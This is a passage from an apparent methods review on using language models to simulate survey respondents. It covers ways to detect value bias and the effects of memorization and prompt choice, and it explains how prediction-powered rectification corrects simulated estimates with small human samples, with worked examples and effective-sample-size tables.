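An average can also hide a few very large errors. Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, instead plot the errors on all questions from smallest to largest. They had four models answer 235 questions from the World Values Survey, with 200 simulated answers and about 500 human ones per question. Because the human means are uncertain, they calculate a range of plausible values for each mean and use the value that gives the largest error. They also read the curve at a slightly higher point, because the true mean sometimes falls outside that range. For example, they read it at about the 83rd percentile to estimate the error that 80 percent of questions stay below.

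GPT-4o had the most consistent curve, followed closely by GPT-5 mini. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 made much larger errors on their worst questions. All four models beat random guessing on more than 80 percent of questions, but not on the hardest ones. A simple method that predicted each answer from people's answers to similar questions also did well on most of the survey.

These curves use squared errors, so they don't show the direction of the errors. But the method works with any continuous measure of error that is never negative and is zero for a perfect match. After coding the items, a researcher could draw one curve that counts only errors toward the green end and another that counts only errors away from it. A general green lean would raise the first curve across most questions, whereas a few badly misjudged topics would raise only its upper end.

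### What the checks miss

None of these checks can measure the error on a question that no person has answered. The researcher has to assume that this error will resemble the errors on similar questions, an assumption the machine bias account contradicts. In Baltimore, the simulation was within 0.10 of the human mean on 14 of the 22 new questions, but it was off by 0.37 on walking and by 0.31 on where residents wanted to live in three years. A researcher could not have predicted those two errors from the other 20 results.

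Memorization can hide a lean, because a model that recalls a survey's published results will show no lean on that survey but may still lean on new questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked their models to recite the Lithuanian survey items. No model came close to the exact wording more than 4.7 percent of the time, and models that recalled more did not simulate people better. Word-for-word memory is therefore an unlikely explanation for their results, but a model could remember a survey's findings without remembering its wording.

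The researcher's own choices are harder to guard against. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales with 252 combinations of model, settings, persona detail and layout. The correlation between the scales was 0.26 among the people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. The human figure is uncertain because the sample is small, but in a reanalysis of one of Argyle and colleagues' studies with 500 people, the match between human and simulated patterns also varied widely, from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the original GPT-3 data. A researcher who tried enough prompts could probably find one that showed no lean, or one that showed a large lean.

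Cummins recommends choosing the prompt with one part of the human data and testing it on another. In the small study, the combination that came closest to the human correlation in the first half missed it by 0.003, but in the second half it missed by 0.381. In the larger study, the best combination's match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Researchers should also choose the prompt by the measure their study needs. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that a prompt can match more people's individual answers while making the overall distribution worse.

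Cummins also advises researchers to preregister the reasonable combinations of settings and report every result. For a value bias, this means plotting the average signed error under each combination. If nearly all the errors have the same sign, the lean doesn't depend on one particular prompt. If the sign changes with the temperature or the persona format, the researcher can't attribute a lean to the model in general.

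## How a small human sample corrects a simulated one

Researchers can use the same human answers that reveal a bias in simulated answers to correct it. Some argue that simulated answers can support conclusions about people only when combined with human ones. On this view, the cause of a bias matters less, because researchers can correct the bias without knowing what caused it.

### Validation and calibration

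Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways of justifying a simulated result. In heuristic validation, a researcher shows that simulated participants resemble people on some questions, then uses them without correction on related questions. In statistical calibration, the researcher also asks some real people the question under study, then estimates the model's error and adjusts for it. Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploratory work, such as choosing which study to run, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

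One reason is that models may have memorized published results, which researchers can rarely rule out because the companies that make the strongest models don't publish their training data.

Even small errors can produce a false conclusion if they are related to what the researcher is studying. For example, opposite errors for liberals and conservatives can distort the gap between them. Hullman and colleagues cite a computer simulation in which a model predicted a yes-or-no label with 90 percent accuracy. A regression estimate based on those predictions was still off by about 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

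### Rectification step by step

Rectification corrects a simulated estimate by the error measured on people who answered the same question. It starts from a piece of arithmetic that holds in any population:

average human answer = average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer).

A model can supply the first term on the right cheaply for a large number of profiles, N. The second term requires people, but a smaller number, n, can be enough to estimate it. The procedure has four steps:

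1. Simulate an answer for each of N profiles from the target population.
2. Put the question to n people chosen at random from the same population, and simulate their answers with the same model and prompt.
3. Subtract each person's simulated answer from their real one, and average the differences.
4. Add that average to the simulated mean from the first step.

Suppose 78 percent of 10,000 simulated participants support a carbon tax. The researcher also asks 500 people. Of these, 65 percent support the tax, compared with 77 percent of their simulated counterparts. The average error is 65 − 77 = −12 points, so the rectified estimate is 78 − 12 = 66 percent.

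The corrected estimate is one point higher than the human result because simulated support was one point lower among the 500 than among the 10,000. If the model predicts support better than chance, the 500 people were probably a little less supportive than the public as a whole.

The estimate is unbiased whatever the model's values are. The 500 people and the 10,000 profiles come from the same population, so apart from chance, the model's average lean is the same in both. The lean raises the simulated mean and lowers the correction by the same amount. If a greener model raised both simulated figures by 10 points, the result would be 88 + (65 − 87) = 66 percent again. If a model simulated everyone as supporting the tax, the result would be 100 + (65 − 100) = 65 percent, which is the human sample's figure.

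"Unbiased" means that the errors would average out over many random samples. Any single sample can still be off, which Hullman and colleagues say researchers often overlook.

The guarantee also depends on how the researcher chose the people. If the 500 come from an online panel that is greener than the public, the rectified estimate will be too green. Weighting the panel by known characteristics of the population can help, but only if those characteristics account for the difference. The people used for the correction must also be different from any used to train the model or choose the prompt. Otherwise the model's errors will look smaller on those people than they are on everyone else. Because the method estimates the result a full human survey would have produced, any social desirability bias in people's answers remains.

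Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the general version of this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It works with any prediction model and gives valid confidence intervals for medians and regression coefficients as well as means. For means, it is essentially what survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator. The 95 percent interval is

rectified mean ± 1.96 × √[variance of (human − simulated) / n + variance of simulated answers / N].

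Rectification corrects only the estimate and leaves the 10,000 simulated answers unchanged, so a researcher who wants to know how support varies with age has to rectify that relationship separately. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) applies rectification to simulated surveys about COVID-19 misinformation and scores the relationships between answers as well as the totals.

### How much the simulated answers add

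An unbiased estimate can be less precise than the human answers alone. In the carbon tax example, the 500 human answers have a margin of error of 4.2 points. If people's real and simulated answers correlate at 0.6, rectification reduces the margin to 3.6 points. But if the correlation is 0.2, the margin rises to 5.0 points, because subtracting poor predictions adds noise.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) addressed this problem in *PPI++* by adding a weight, λ:

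estimate = human mean + λ × (simulated mean of all N profiles − simulated mean of the n people).

A weight of 0 gives the human result, 65 percent, and a weight of 1 gives the fully rectified result, 66 percent. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, because the difference in brackets averages zero over many random samples. In the example, the best weight is about 0.22 if the correlation is 0.2, for an estimate of 65.2 percent, and about 0.66 if the correlation is 0.6, for an estimate of 65.7 percent.

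Chen, Guo and Li (2026) work out what this means for planning a study in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. With the best weight and a correlation of ρ between human and simulated answers,

variance = (variance of human answers / n) × [1 − ρ² × N / (N + n)].

Dividing n by the part in square brackets gives the effective sample size, the number of people a survey would need for the same precision without a model. The table shows the gain for 500 people and 10,000 simulated answers.

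| Correlation | Variance multiplied by | Effective sample size | Extra people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 520 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 590 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 761 | 261 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 1,280 | 780 |

Because the formula squares the correlation, weak predictions add very little. At the average correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, 10,000 simulated answers improve a survey of 500 people only as much as about 20 more participants would. Simulating more profiles hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.6, going from 10,000 simulated answers to a million raises the gain from 261 extra participants to 281.

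A bias that shifts every simulated answer by the same amount doesn't weaken the correction, because it doesn't affect the correlation between simulated and human answers. A model that gives the same answer for everyone adds nothing, even if that answer is exactly the public's average. For a researcher who plans to rectify, a biased model that predicts how people's answers differ is therefore more useful than an unbiased one that doesn't.

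Whether the gain is worth the money depends on prices. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) use illustrative prices of $5 for a human response and one cent for a prediction in their software guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*. At those prices, simulating the 10,000 profiles and the 500 people costs $105, the same as 21 more human responses. Spending that money on people would work just as well if the correlation is 0.2, but if it is 0.6, the simulation adds precision that would otherwise cost about $1,300.

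In real surveys, the gains from adding simulated answers to human ones have been small. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) had four small models answer questions about Americans' daily calories, their standard of living compared with their parents', and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the average error of the four simulation methods ranged from 35 to 86 percent of the true value. Rectification with 100 human answers and a tuned weight on the simulated ones reduced it to between 3 and 5 percent. But the average weight was between 0.05 and 0.3, depending on the question, so most of the improvement came from the human answers. The simulated answers raised the effective sample size by 14 percent at best and usually by much less. With a weight of 1, they reduced it by about a third or more on average.

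*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Among the calibrated methods, giving the simulated answers full weight produced the largest errors, and the typical estimated weight was only 0.11 to 0.12. With 10 percent of the human data available for calibration, the weighted estimate was about as accurate as the human answers alone.

Small human samples can also make the gain look larger than it is. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that if researchers estimate the weight from the same people and then treat it as fixed, the calculated variance is always lower than the variance for the human answers alone, even when the predictions are useless. Van Loon and Kanopka recommend cross-fitting, in which researchers estimate the weight on half the people, apply it to the other half, and then swap the halves.

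Researchers may gain more by using a model's past performance to decide which questions need the most people. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* tests this on a set of digital twins and a large American political survey. The best weight for the model's answers was zero on 26 of 68 questions in the first dataset and 40 of 133 in the second, and weighted rectification alone reduced the mean squared error by 3.6 and 1.5 percent. The reductions rose to 11.4 and 10.5 percent when the researchers also assigned more people to the questions where they expected the model to help least. A question with four times as much variance left after correction as another should get twice as many people. This allocation works only if respondents don't all have to answer every question.

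### Experiments with human and simulated participants

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) brought prediction-powered inference to experiments with language models in *The Mixed Subjects Design*. They treat people's responses as the gold standard and a model's predictions as observations that may or may not be informative. Their power analysis helps researchers choose how many human responses and how many predictions to pay for.

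In an experiment, the researcher rectifies the treated and control groups separately, then subtracts the control estimate from the treated one. In the earlier example of user drift, a message raised real support for a carbon tax from 60 to 62 but simulated support from 60 to 66, so a simple comparison of the simulated groups gives an effect of 6 points. Apart from sampling error, rectification corrects the treated group by −4 and the control group by zero, which removes the bias from the drift and gives the true effect of 2 points.

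The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts which people in a group will give higher or lower answers. A high correlation between simulated and real effects across many experiments is not enough, because a model could predict which messages tend to work and still be unable to predict which of two similar people will support a tax.

As a rough guide, Van Loon and Kanopka suggest that a correlation above 0.3 reduces variance modestly, one above 0.5 substantially and one above 0.7 by a large amount. They also suggest separate weights for the treated and control groups when the model predicts one better than the other. In the largest application that Hullman and colleagues discuss, Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, which corresponds to a correlation of about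 0.35 in the formula above.

Hullman and colleagues suggest that by the time researchers have enough human answers to estimate the model's error reliably, they may have enough to answer the original question without the model. Simulating answers and correcting them is easier to justify when human responses are expensive and a little more precision matters, as in some studies of health interventions.

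### New questions, later years and small groups

Rectification can't help with a question that no person has answered, yet simulation would be most useful for new questions. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) partly solve this problem in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* They widen the confidence interval around the simulated mean by limiting the number of simulated answers used to compute it, but they don't correct the mean itself.

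Suppose 40 percent of people would say yes to a question, but the model simulates a yes 60 percent of the time. With 1,000 simulated answers, the usual 95 percent interval runs from 57 to 63 percent, which excludes 40 percent. With only 20 answers and the same result, it runs from about 39 to 81 percent and includes the true figure. To choose how many answers to simulate, Huang and colleagues use similar past questions with known human answers. They take the largest number at which slightly widened intervals still rarely miss the human results.

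The guarantee holds on average across questions like the past ones, so it can fail for an individual question. It offers little protection if the new question is unlike the past ones.

A correction measured on one topic may make estimates on another less accurate. Simulated Singaporeans rated divorce 1.88 points too acceptable on a ten-point scale. If a researcher had subtracted that error from the simulated average for benefits fraud, which was already too low at 1.00, the result would have been −0.88, on a scale that starts at 1. On the machine bias account, borrowing a correction from another topic normally carries this risk.

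Researchers can instead use simulations of new questions only to decide what to ask. In the preregistered Baltimore study, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, simulated residents' answers predicted well which questions would divide city from county residents (a rank correlation of 0.88) and Black from White residents (0.68). The estimates then came from human respondents.

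Corrections also go out of date. Public opinion changes while a model's training data stay the same, so *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends checking a model periodically against fresh human samples. If a company replaces the model behind a service, the correction is immediately out of date because it was based on the old model's errors.

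Estimates for small groups are imprecise even when the survey is new and the human sample is random. If 50 of the 500 people belong to a group, the margin of error for that group is about 13 points when support is near 65 percent. With a correlation of 0.2, weighted rectification barely reduces that margin.

Applying the correction for the whole public to each group would avoid that uncertainty but could increase some groups' errors. In the invented climate survey, the simulation overstated skeptics' worry by 0.80 points and understated greens' worry by 0.24, for an average error of +0.28. Subtracting 0.28 from everyone's score would fix the average and reduce the skeptics' error to +0.52, but the greens' error would grow from −0.24 to −0.52. In Krsteski and colleagues' test with real data on calories, a single correction reduced the error for men from 13.9 to 8.7 percent but raised it for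 women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent.

### Simple recalibration

A simpler approach is to fit a line that predicts human answers from simulated ones:

human answer = a + b × simulated answer.

The researcher then puts the simulated mean for the whole population into the equation. If the line was fitted to a random sample of people who answered the same question, this is the same as weighted rectification with b as the weight. The fitted line always passes through the point defined by the two sample means, so the result equals the human mean plus b times the difference between the simulated population mean and the simulated sample mean. With a large sample, this gives a sound estimate of the population average even if the true relationship is curved.

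If the researcher applies the line to a new case, such as another question or a group that received a different message, the line may not fit, and there are no human answers to check it against.

The earlier example of a pull toward the default, with weights of 60 percent on the public's real view and 40 percent on the default, shows how this can go wrong. If the default is 4.0 on a whole set of climate questions, a researcher who compares human and simulated means finds a perfect line:

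human mean = (simulated mean − 1.6) / 0.6.

On the tax question, the default is 2.5, the real mean is 3.30, and the simulated mean is 2.98, an error of −0.32. Although the climate line fitted every climate question exactly, here it changes the simulated mean to 2.30, an error of −1.00.

The relationship between simulated and human results may also be nonlinear. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) used a language model to predict how often people clicked on different versions in online experiments. It estimated the relationship between predictions and clicks from some experiments and applied it to others. Fitting a straight line reduced the error, but the estimated effect was still significantly too small. More flexible methods, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees, brought the estimate within sampling error of the human result. Such methods need many past human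 results from similar studies, which a researcher surveying a new topic is unlikely to have.
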